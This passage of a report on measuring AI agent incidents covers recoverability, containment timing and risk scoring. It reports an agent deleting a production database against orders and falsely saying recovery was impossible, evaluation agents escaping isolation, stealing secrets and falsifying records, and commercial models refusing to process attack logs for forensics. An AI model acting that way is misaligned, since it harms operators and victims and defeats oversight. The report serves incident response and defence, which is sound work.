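A restore repairs the operators' own systems, but recipients of the 18 emails still know the details in them. If an agent has disclosed a password, the operators have to change it. Waghmare and Sufi classify a message to outsiders as irreversible even if the agent can delete the stored copy.

Compensating for an action can still leave other people worse off. The definition of a compensable action requires an outcome that is acceptable to the principal, the party on whose authority the agent acts. For example, a shop might be willing to pay a $50 fee to cancel its orders, but the supplier may have already turned away another buyer. An assessment of reversibility should therefore state whose losses it counts.

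Restoring the agent to an earlier point can create new harm. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes how a restored agent may repeat a step with a slightly different request. The outside service treats the repeated request as new, so a customer could pay twice. To prevent this, the system has to record each irreversible effect and reuse the recorded result when the agent reaches that step again.

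Poisoned memory can also survive a restore. Suppose text in a delivery note misled the shop's agent, and the agent saved a memory entry based on it. If the agent stores its memory outside the customer database, restoring the database would not remove the entry, and the agent could repeat the damage on its next task. Restoring a snapshot taken after the customer typed the text would also bring back the original instructions. Deleting the memory entry may not be enough, because summaries and search indexes can contain copies derived from it. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that tests whether updating or deleting an entry carries through to the entries that depend on it. Memory systems scored 3% on one group of its tasks and 1% on another.

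Few researchers have worked on this kind of recovery. Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 (6%) expose any rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. The 27 include systems that revert an agent's memory, compensate for half-finished work, or undo effects on the outside world, and the survey describes the last kind as even rarer. The survey deliberately searched for work on rollback and related topics, so an oversight is unlikely to explain the small number, though the survey does not claim to include every relevant paper.

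### Recovery objectives

Organisations usually set two targets for restoring a system. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data they are willing to lose, expressed as a length of time. The recovery time objective is the longest they are willing to be without a working system. Both are targets, and operators have to compare them with what a restore achieves:

data loss window = time of first harmful action − time of last clean copy

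Suppose the invented shop takes a snapshot every hour, and the agent makes its first harmful write 40 minutes after the latest one. The data loss window is 40 minutes, which exceeds a recovery point objective of 30 minutes. If containment takes another 15 minutes and the shop then restores the whole database, it loses 55 minutes of data, including the orders customers placed during containment. A log of individual changes could reduce the loss if the shop can replay the customers' changes without the agent's.

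The recovery time objective normally covers the whole outage, but recovery time, as a stage of incident response, starts only at containment. If the objective is 60 minutes and the outage begins with the first harmful write, the shop would have 45 minutes left after containment to restore and verify the database.

The age of the oldest copy also matters when corruption is slow. Under a limit of 200 writes a day, the shop's agent could spread its damage over 20 days. If the shop kept only seven daily snapshots and nobody noticed for ten days, every snapshot would contain damage. The shop therefore needs to keep copies for longer than a problem might go undetected.

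### Backups the agent can delete

A backup provides protection only if it survives the incident. The count that matters is

independent copies = recovery copies − copies the agent could alter or delete

The analyst should count only copies outside the agent's effective authority. Suppose the invented shop has a live replica, a snapshot in the same cloud account and a copy in a separate account. The replica would repeat a deletion within seconds, and the agent could delete the snapshot with a token for the whole account, so only the copy in the separate account counts. At PocketOS, the backups that disappeared in the same call as the database would not have counted. Any estimate of expected harm that is reduced to account for recoverability should exclude such backups too.

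Letting only administrators open a backup can make a deletion look less reversible, even though the data are safer. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, a deletion is restorable only if the agent can reverse it without help, so one that requires an administrator counts as hard to recover. Letting the agent restore backups but not delete them would avoid this, but a restore can erase work done since the backup. It is better to report separately whether the agent can undo an action and whether the operators can undo it after losing control of the agent.

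### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent wrongly told its user that his data could not be recovered. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, an online development platform. By his account, the agent deleted the production database after he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data.

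Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. That change limits what the agent can reach, but it doesn't address the agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered. A user who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data or rebuilt the database over it. The opposite error would be worse, because an agent that wrongly described a deletion as recoverable could persuade someone to approve it.

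An agent's statement about recoverability is model output and may not reflect the state of the backup system. Operators can get better evidence from restore drills:

restore success rate = restores verified as complete ÷ restores attempted

A drill for the invented shop would apply the 360 restorable writes to a copy of the database, add some new customer orders, and then attempt the restore with the agent's credentials revoked. The restore succeeds only if the old values return and the new orders remain.

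## Measuring the time to detect, contain and recover

The restore drill at the invented shop starts after the agent's credentials have stopped working. In a real incident, people first have to notice the harm, trace it to the agent and stop it, and the agent may keep working in the meantime. Recording when each step ends shows how long each one takes.

### Eight timestamps

The table shows one incident at the invented shop. It keeps the shop's 15-minute containment time and adds invented times for the intermediate steps and the repair.

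| Timestamp | Minute | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | 0 | |
| Detection | 4 | Logs that reach a monitoring system quickly |
| Attribution to an agent | 6 | A separate identity for each agent in the logs |
| Decision to stop it | 9 | An accountable owner with the authority to decide |
| Revocation issued | 10 | A list of the agent's credentials and a way to revoke them |
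| Revocation effective | 15 | Short-lived tokens or a network block |
| State restored | 40 | Clean copies and a rehearsed recovery plan |
| Restoration verified | 50 | Checks that staff wrote before the incident |

Containment time and recovery time are differences between these timestamps:

containment time = revocation effective − first harmful action = 15 minutes

recovery time = restoration verified − revocation effective = 35 minutes

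A fast alert does not guarantee fast containment. Even if the shop's alert fired instantly, the other steps would still take 11 minutes, long enough for the agent to alter 33,000 records. Making cached tokens expire immediately would save more time than an instant alert.

The formula assumes that one revocation closes every route by which the agent can do harm. If there are several routes, the slowest one determines the result:

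containment time = time the last route closes − time of the first harmful action

Suppose the shop's agent also held a key to an email service, and nobody revoked it until minute 40. Containment would then take 40 minutes, even though the database was safe after 15. A network block can close several routes at once without waiting for tokens to expire, but it does not stop someone from using a copied token elsewhere.

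The steps can also happen in a different order. Operators may block a suspicious connection before they know an agent is behind it, in which case attribution comes after containment.

### What an average hides

Suppose one company contains each of 100 incidents in 15 minutes. Another contains 99 incidents in 5 minutes each and the last in 1,005 minutes. Both have a mean containment time of 15 minutes. If their agents worked as fast as the invented shop's, the worst incident at the first company would affect 45,000 records, and the worst at the second would affect all 400,000.

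The median and the 95th percentile at the second company are both 5 minutes. Only the maximum shows the slow case, so a company should report the maximum alongside the median. As with repair times for software flaws, the record should include incidents that are still open, for example as "more than 30 days". Undetected incidents have no containment time, so even a complete record covers only the harm that people noticed.

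In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% of respondents said that detection and response took five hours or longer. Survey answers are less precise than timestamps, but a delay this long matters because the invented shop's agent could alter every record in 133 minutes, less than half that time.

Most organisations will have too few incidents to calculate useful statistics, so they need drills. An announced drill on a weekday morning measures containment time under favourable conditions. Unannounced drills at night and on weekends give a better idea of how long the slow cases take.

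### How long the Hugging Face intrusion lasted

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

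Published accounts give different durations because they measure different things:

| What the period covers | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the agent actions that Hugging Face recovered | July 9, 02:28 | July 13, 14:14 | 107 h 46 min |
| From the first confirmed leak of internal data | July 11, 04:38 | July 13, 14:14 | 57 h 36 min |
| From the first command the agents ran on Hugging Face's systems | July 11, 16:07 | July 13, 14:14 | 46 h 7 min |

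The longest period, four and a half days, comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) and includes the agents' escape from OpenAI's environment and their preparations on other services. Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". That agrees with the 57.6 hours, or 2.4 days, counted from OpenAI's timestamp for the first leak.

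An independent investigation supports the shorter period. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the start of the attack to July 11 and the loss of access to July 13. The investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their runs.

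For Hugging Face, the relevant containment time is at most about 58 hours, and may be somewhat less because noze reports that the security team had cut network access before the last recorded action.

A drop in activity would have been a misleading sign of containment. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended at about the same time early on July 12, but could not determine why. The agents that stopped included all the central coordinators the researchers had identified. Other agents continued, and OpenAI's timeline records them downloading Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on July 13.

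Detection seems to account for most of the 58 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, July 13, or later, at least 43 hours passed between the first leak and detection. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not raise their priority or connect them in time. The time to first signal was therefore shorter than the time to detection, and reporting only the time to first signal would make the monitoring look better than it was.

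The intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This should shorten the time before a person looks at an alert, provided the monitoring system classifies the signal as serious.

### Alerts that did not lead to containment

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

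The events of late June show the gap between detection and containment more clearly. On June 26, test agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

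Detection and attribution had therefore succeeded within about a day. The agents kept working until their activity made the service unavailable on July 4. The next day, responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Eight days had passed since the alert, mostly because nobody had decided to stop the agents.

The repair that followed shows why recovery time should end with verification. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of Artifactory online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. Recovery would have been complete then if it only meant restoring the service. But agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours later. They used a different flaw, so a test that only repeated the earlier attack would probably have passed.

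On July 19, another alert did lead to action:

| Event on July 19–20 | Time (UTC) | Time since alert |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool raises an alert | 12:03 | 0 |
| Agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for security tools | 14:43 | 2 h 40 min |
| Agents gain full control of an underlying machine | 15:59 | 3 h 56 min |
| An agent creates an administrator account | 16:48 | 4 h 45 min |
| Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
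| Responders delete the administrator account | 00:55 | 12 h 52 min |

The agents greatly extended their access after the alert. A measure that stopped at detection would miss all of that.

As part of its plan, OpenAI is writing rules about which agent behaviours require escalation, and will specify who can pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. Drills could test these changes by measuring the time from attribution to the decision to stop an agent. The report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

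### When to stop an agent automatically

An organisation could remove the decision step by stopping the agent whenever an alert fires. How much harmless work this interrupts depends on how many alerts are false. Suppose the invented shop's monitor catches both of the harmful tasks in a typical month and also flags 1% of the 1,998 harmless ones. It would stop the agent about 22 times, and 20 of those stops (91%) would be unnecessary.

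That may be acceptable if each stop is a short pause that the owner can lift after checking the logs. Revoking every credential and rebuilding the database each time would be far too disruptive. More disruptive responses should therefore require stronger evidence. For example, one suspicious write could trigger a pause, while revocation could require confirmation from a person or a second signal.

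The harm a pause does also depends on what the agent is doing. Pausing the shop's agent might delay price changes that customers can see. An internal evaluation serves no customers, so pausing the ExploitGym run on June 27 would probably have done OpenAI little harm compared with letting it continue.

### Identifying every agent and every credential

An incident may involve many agents, and stopping one may barely reduce the harm. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. New agents found the board and joined in, using credentials and tools that earlier agents had shared. The responders therefore had to stop the whole group and remove what it had left behind.

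Shared credentials make attribution harder. Many workloads in OpenAI's research environment used the same Artifactory credential. If a log identifies callers only by a shared credential, investigators cannot tell from it which agent made a request. Revoking the credential also cuts off every workload that uses it, including those doing legitimate work. A separate credential for each run would solve both problems.

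Logs are also less reliable if an agent can change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in about 7% of the run records they examined. These falsifications were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scoring, not human investigators. An investigator would still have read a false account of what those agents did. Evidence for the timestamps should therefore come from systems outside the agent's effective authority, such as the service that received the call.

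The date on which OpenAI contained its agents depends on which agents count:

- By July 20, it had blocked ExploitGym from running.
- By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down.
- On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.
- On July 29, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had found after the earlier shutdown.

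Containment took from one to ten days, counting from the alert on July 19. Ten days is the safest figure for claiming that OpenAI had stopped every version of the model, because an agent missing from the inventory can keep running after a shutdown that looks complete.

Leftover credentials can also undo containment. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material that the earlier activity had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. They could create new administrator credentials as needed, so revoking the ones in use would not have kept them out.

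A useful measure for this part of the response is

revocation coverage = exposed credentials revoked ÷ credentials exposed

The denominator is hard to determine. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the agents' traffic, according to noze. Revoking only the secrets found by the simple search would have given 25% coverage. Hugging Face also began replacing its secrets more widely as a precaution, which is slower but does not require a complete list of what the agents took.

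Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the logs because they contained real attack commands, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A recovery rehearsal might have found this problem, but only with realistic logs, because harmless sample data would not have triggered the refusals.

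### When affected parties find out

If an agent damages someone else's systems, its operator may be unable to revoke the affected credentials. Only the victim can do that, so a further interval matters:

notification delay = time the affected party learns of the incident − first harmful action

On July 20, nine days after the first leak, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the possible involvement of OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI asked about. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion itself, those credentials might have remained valid for another week.

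Other incidents in 2026 took much longer to come to light. The access to Australia's Medicare portal occurred on June 18, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public disclosure came at least 91 days after the earliest of them.

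These delays don't measure containment time, because an agent may have stopped long before anyone reported what it did. A company may also inform the victims before the public. But if victims were notified late, they may have had no reason to change their credentials or check their data until then.

### AIR and automated response

Automated systems can respond much faster than people if they can recognise an incident. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's work after each relevant tool call. A developer writes rules that each name a tool, describe an incident in plain language, and list the steps to contain and repair it. One rule checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the agent must delete the copy and look for others.

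The agent's own model checks whether an incident has occurred, then carries out the repair and ends the task. In a final stage called eradication, it writes a new rule to block similar plans.

The researchers used GPT-5 to run three kinds of agent: one writes and runs code, one handles household objects in a test environment, and one uses a web browser. The table shows the combined results for all risk categories.

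| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Check | Response | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 repairable | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

The perfect repair rate for coding covers only 7 of the 25 risk categories. The other 445 incidents (78%) were in categories the researchers considered irreversible, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, so AIR could only try to prevent them from happening again.

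The check time starts when a tool call triggers a rule, so the first harmful action is already complete by then. AIR could not have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted in one call. It is better suited to harm that builds up over many steps. Xiao and colleagues warn that their timings are not comparable with the times companies report for whole breaches, which are often days or months.

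Checking also slows harmless work. The household agent's average time on safe tasks rose from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds (44%), and the browser agent's rose from 64.8 to 90.6 seconds (40%). The slowdown could be greater for an agent that acts quickly. The invented shop's agent can write every two seconds. If each write required a 6.9-second check, its maximum rate would fall from 30 writes a minute to fewer than 7. This lower rate would limit damage even when the check failed to detect an incident.

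AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks. The browser result is weaker than it looks because the agent completed only 8 of the 35 tasks and may have failed the others before reaching a step that could have caused a false alarm.

Written repair instructions improved the results. When the researchers removed them and let the agents work out their own response, the household agent's repair rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0%, and its response time rose from 22.2 to 28.7 seconds. The browser agent's repair rate fell from 97.7% to 76.6%. The browser rates match 43 of 44 and 36 of 47 incidents, so the first may exclude incidents that AIR failed to detect. Counting all 47 would lower it to 91.5%, still well above 76.6%. These results support writing recovery plans in advance, even for agents that can plan for themselves.

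The researchers also had GPT-5 write the rules. Detection remained at 85–96%, but some of the rules specified impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file that had no copy. A person should therefore check such rules before an organisation relies on them.

To test eradication, Xiao and colleagues ran the same sample of risky tasks three times, keeping the new rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. Because the tasks were the same, the fall shows that the rules prevented repeat incidents, but it is weaker evidence that they would prevent new kinds.

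AIR depends on the model that caused the harm to recognise and repair it. This is reasonable for an honest mistake, but it is a poor defence against an agent that is following an attacker's instructions or falsifying its records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Those cases need a separate monitor and a way to cut off the agent's access without its cooperation.

### What people consider a good recovery

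Even when an agent cooperates, people may disagree about how best to repair the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines harm recovery as moving a computer from a harmful state to a safe one in the way people would prefer. In the paper's example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious. The agent could disconnect the computer from the network, undo the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and reinstall everything, but faster options may leave more of the problem in place.

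The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the answers, they derived eight criteria:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm
- how well it focuses on the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
- how well it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it keeps people informed
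- whether it respects the user's choices

In 1,130 comparisons of pairs of plans, people tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough or long-term ones. Their preferences also depended on the situation. For example, communication mattered more when the incident involved granting people access to systems.

Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). If they chose each plan equally often, they would have agreed on about 58% of pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that recovery involves trade-offs with no single correct answer.

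They used the comparisons to train a model that ranks an agent's possible recovery plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on Ubuntu computers that include recovering files, dealing with exposed personal data and removing malicious programs. In human judges' comparisons, the resulting recoveries scored 120 Elo points higher than those of the unmodified agent and 45 points higher than those of an agent that ranked plans using the written criteria. Under the standard Elo formula, these leads correspond to winning about 67% and 56% of comparisons.

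These scores measure preference, so they do not show how often the agent fully repaired the harm or how long the repairs took. The study also assumed that something else had already detected the harm. A good score on BackBench would therefore cover only the last part of the invented shop's timeline.

The preference for quick, targeted repairs could be risky after an intrusion, because they may miss a leftover credential. The shop can reduce that risk by deciding in advance which checks must pass before it calls the recovery complete. Besides the restore drill's checks on old values and new orders, it might require that every token issued before the incident has stopped working.

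## Combining the measures into one score

The measures so far produce a long list of figures for the invented shop. Its agent leaves 55% of its tools unused, could alter 45,000 records before it is contained, and has one independent backup. A security team with a hundred agents would have a hundred such lists and no obvious order for working through them. Several groups have therefore proposed ways to combine many judgements about an agent into one score.

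### How AIVSS calculates a score

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes software security guidance, developed the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS extends the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard rating of software flaws from 0 to 10, because an agent can make the same flaw more harmful. In OWASP's example, a flaw lets an attacker run commands on a database. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could also read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

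The assessor first rates the flaw with CVSS version 4.0, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The right-hand column shows OWASP's scores for an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them for privileged actions.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Access-control case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Changes production systems without human approval | 1 |
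| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account | 1 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely on identical inputs, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 1 |
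| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex groups of agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools, control flow or code | 0 |
| Factor sum | | 8.0 |

Two formulas combine these inputs:

uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported one. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial controls, and 0.67 for strong, validated controls that hold under real conditions. OWASP uses a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00 unless the assessor has evidence for other values.

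The flaw in the access-control case has a CVSS base of 8.7, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.01 and the score is 9.7. Strong mitigation would reduce it to 9.71 × 0.67 = 6.5.

### Why some changes barely move the score

The uplift can raise a score from its CVSS base to at most 10. In the access-control case, all ten factors together can add at most 1.3 points.

| Change to the access-control case | Score | Severity band |
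|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | Critical |
| Non-determinism rises from 0.5 to 1 | 9.8 | Critical |
| All ten factors are 1 | 10.0 | Critical |
| All ten factors are 0 | 8.7 | High |
| Nobody has reported an exploit | 9.2 | Critical |
| Partial mitigation | 8.1 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 6.5 | Medium |

An agent that became much less predictable would therefore score only a tenth of a point higher. The same half-point change raises the score six times as much when the flaw has a CVSS base of 2.1, because the gap to 10 is then 7.9.

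The formula also creates a floor. With a factor sum of 8.0 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, it simplifies to

unmitigated score = 7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS base

Even a trivial flaw with a base of 0.1 would score 7.8, so every unmitigated flaw in this agent would rank as High or Critical. This follows from OWASP's view that the agent's deployment can matter more than the flaw. But it makes trivial and serious flaws in the same agent hard to tell apart by score.

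The mitigation factor has the largest effect on the score. Scores cannot exceed 10 before mitigation, so partial mitigation caps them at 8.3 and strong mitigation at 6.7. A flaw can therefore be rated Critical only if its controls are weak or absent, and a strongly mitigated flaw cannot be rated above Medium. Because the choice among the three mitigation levels determines the highest possible rating, it needs better evidence than any of the ten factors. Strong mitigation also lowers the access-control score below its CVSS base of 8.7, although OWASP describes the base as a floor.

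None of the ten factors covers backups, reversibility or containment time. An assessor can account for them only when choosing the mitigation factor. If the invented shop halved its containment time, its AIVSS scores would stay the same unless the assessor also moved its controls to the next mitigation level.

### Arithmetic on ordered categories

OWASP calls AIVSS scores ordinal, meaning they rank findings, but the gap between 5 and 6 need not represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings. Yet the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ordered categories.

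The value assigned to the partial level can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent has two factors at the partial level and another has one factor at the full level. If partial is worth 0.5, both have a factor sum of 1.0. If it is worth 0.4, the second agent ranks higher, and if it is worth 0.6, the first does. All three values put partial between none and full, so the categories give no reason to prefer one of them.

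The score weights each factor equally, so full control of a cloud account adds as much to an agent's score as using plain-language prompts. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation as a provisional value agreed by its contributors, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their controls worked. Until then, a fall in the score from 9.7 to 6.5 does not mean that the controls removed a third of the risk.

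OWASP uses severity bands to avoid false precision. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0–8.9 High, 4.0–6.9 Medium, and anything lower is Low. Users should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, but act on a difference that crosses a boundary. Bands prevent arguments over decimals, but a small change near a boundary can still change the rating. In another of OWASP's cases, an employee poisons the store of documents that an agent consults, and the score is 8.9. Raising non-determinism from 0.5 to 1 increases the score to 9.1, which moves the case from High to Critical. The same change made no practical difference to the access-control case.

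Bands also don't help rank cases when most fall into the same one. In the ten cases OWASP works through without mitigation, the CVSS base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are Critical. The AIVSS scores for the same cases range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are Critical. Under OWASP's rule, a team should treat those seven as equally urgent.

OWASP also recommends looking at where a score comes from. In one example, an attacker gradually shifts an agent's goals through conversation. The CVSS base score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score is 7.1, so 5.0 points come from the agent's characteristics. OWASP advises the team to reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the underlying flaw would barely change the score. This advice is useful, but to follow it a team needs the base score and the ten factors, not just the final score.

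### Agents without a conventional flaw

AIVSS scores one vulnerability at a time, so an assessor must first identify one. The PocketOS deletion exploited no software flaw, though an assessor could call the token's excessive scope a vulnerability and give it a CVSS rating. OWASP similarly rates retained credentials and missing logs. The score then depends on whether someone noticed the weakness and how they describe it.

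AIVSS scores each vulnerability separately, so it can help a team decide which known problem to fix first, but it does not rate an agent's overall posture. An agent with twelve vulnerabilities has twelve scores, and OWASP rules out averaging them, while an agent with no recorded vulnerability has no score rather than a score of zero. Proposals such as the agentic posture vulnerability instead record a dangerous combination of settings and access, even when no product has a defect.

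### A decision table instead of a sum

OWASP is also working with partners on a companion method that avoids arithmetic. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses decision trees, in which answers to a few questions lead to a category. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, a draft from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, applies SSVC to agents. An assessor answers three questions:

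- How much can the agent do? (constrained, capable or high leverage)
- How far do its surroundings and memory change its behaviour? (isolated, connected or pervasive)
- How well can people predict and check its behaviour? (verifiable, uncertain or opaque)

A table assigns each of the 27 combinations to one of three levels. Four correspond to a copilot, which works under heavy constraints and human oversight. Sixteen correspond to a specialist, which has significant autonomy in a defined field, and seven to a prime mover, which has broad autonomy. CERT/CC recommends assessing the whole system periodically, for example after a major update, rather than for every vulnerability.

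The shop's fictional agent might count as high leverage, connected and uncertain, which makes it a specialist. If its logs became so poor that nobody could reconstruct its actions, its rating would change from "uncertain" to "opaque", making it a prime mover. Anyone who disagrees with that change can point to the row and propose a different outcome, which is harder to do with a multiplier of 0.97.

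The table still contains questionable judgements. For example, it classes a constrained agent that is also pervasive and opaque as a prime mover, even though the definition of that level includes broad autonomy and the ability to direct other systems. The levels are also coarse, with 16 of the 27 combinations in the middle one, so an agent can improve considerably without changing level. The shop agent would remain a specialist even if better logs made its behaviour verifiable.

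### Expected harm as a product

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the money they would fail to recover, and the amount owed at that point. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Their version is

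expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity after recovery × blast radius

Unlike an AIVSS score, the result can have a unit, such as dollars per task. If *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step and *T* is the number of steps before someone reviews the work, the first term is

probability of harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With a 0.4% chance at each step, the probability is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although the paper describes the growth as faster than proportional.

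The second term reduces the initial damage by the part that operators recover:

severity after recovery = initial severity × (1 − chance of detection in time × chance of repair once detected)

The third term is the exposure an action can reach, including permissions the agent rarely uses. Banks face a similar problem with a credit line that a customer has not fully drawn, because a customer in trouble may draw the rest before defaulting. They count a fraction of the undrawn amount as exposure. Nagaraj and Lee propose a corresponding capability conversion factor for dormant permissions. In the banks' form, this gives

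blast radius = exposure in normal use + conversion factor × dormant exposure

Suppose that, of the 45,000 records the invented shop's agent could alter before containment, 9,000 are exposed through the two write tools it normally uses and 36,000 through the six idle tools. Applying a conversion factor of 0.5 to the idle tools' records gives a blast radius of 9,000 + 0.5 × 36,000 = 27,000 records.

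The shop can calculate its expected harm. Suppose one task in a thousand goes wrong, each altered record costs $2 before recovery, the shop detects 90% of incidents in time, and it can repair 80% of those. Severity after recovery is 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = $0.56 a record. Expected harm is then 0.001 × 0.56 × 27,000 = $15.12 a task, or about $30,000 over 2,000 tasks a month. The monthly figure would be about $10,000 with a conversion factor of 0 and about $50,000 with a factor of 1.

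That fivefold range comes from a single unknown. The shop's logs show which permissions are idle in normal use, but Nagaraj and Lee expect the conversion factor to be highest under attack, when normal logs are least informative. A worst-case estimate should therefore use a factor of 1. Configuration supplies part of every term and all of none:

| Term | What configuration can supply | What needs other evidence |
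|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful action | Number of steps allowed before review | Chance of a harmful action at each step |
| Severity after recovery | Whether a backup or undo function exists | How often detection and repair succeed |
| Blast radius | Reach, enforced limits and dormant permissions | How much dormant access an incident would activate |

Drills can supply the missing recovery figures. The chance of a harmful action has to come from behavioural tests or the agent's record in operation.

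### Why multiplying averages understates the harm

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the terms vary independently. An attack can change all three at once by making harmful actions more likely, letting the attacker suppress the logs that responders rely on, and activating permissions the agent would not otherwise use.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes of 12 steps each. In the 3% of episodes with an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the damage fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 an episode, while the average loss in the simulation was $1,775, about 2.1 times as much. Attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

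These parameters are illustrative, so the factor of 2.1 is not an estimate for real agents. The error goes in the same direction whenever the terms tend to worsen together. An analyst can reduce the error by calculating expected harm separately for normal and attacked tasks, then weighting the two results by how often each type of task occurs. That requires an estimate of how often attacks happen, which few organisations have.

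Even a correct average can hide rare but very large losses. In the simulation, the average loss was $1,775 an episode, but one episode in a thousand lost more than $373,000, or 210 times the average. A company that could afford the average loss might not survive one that large.

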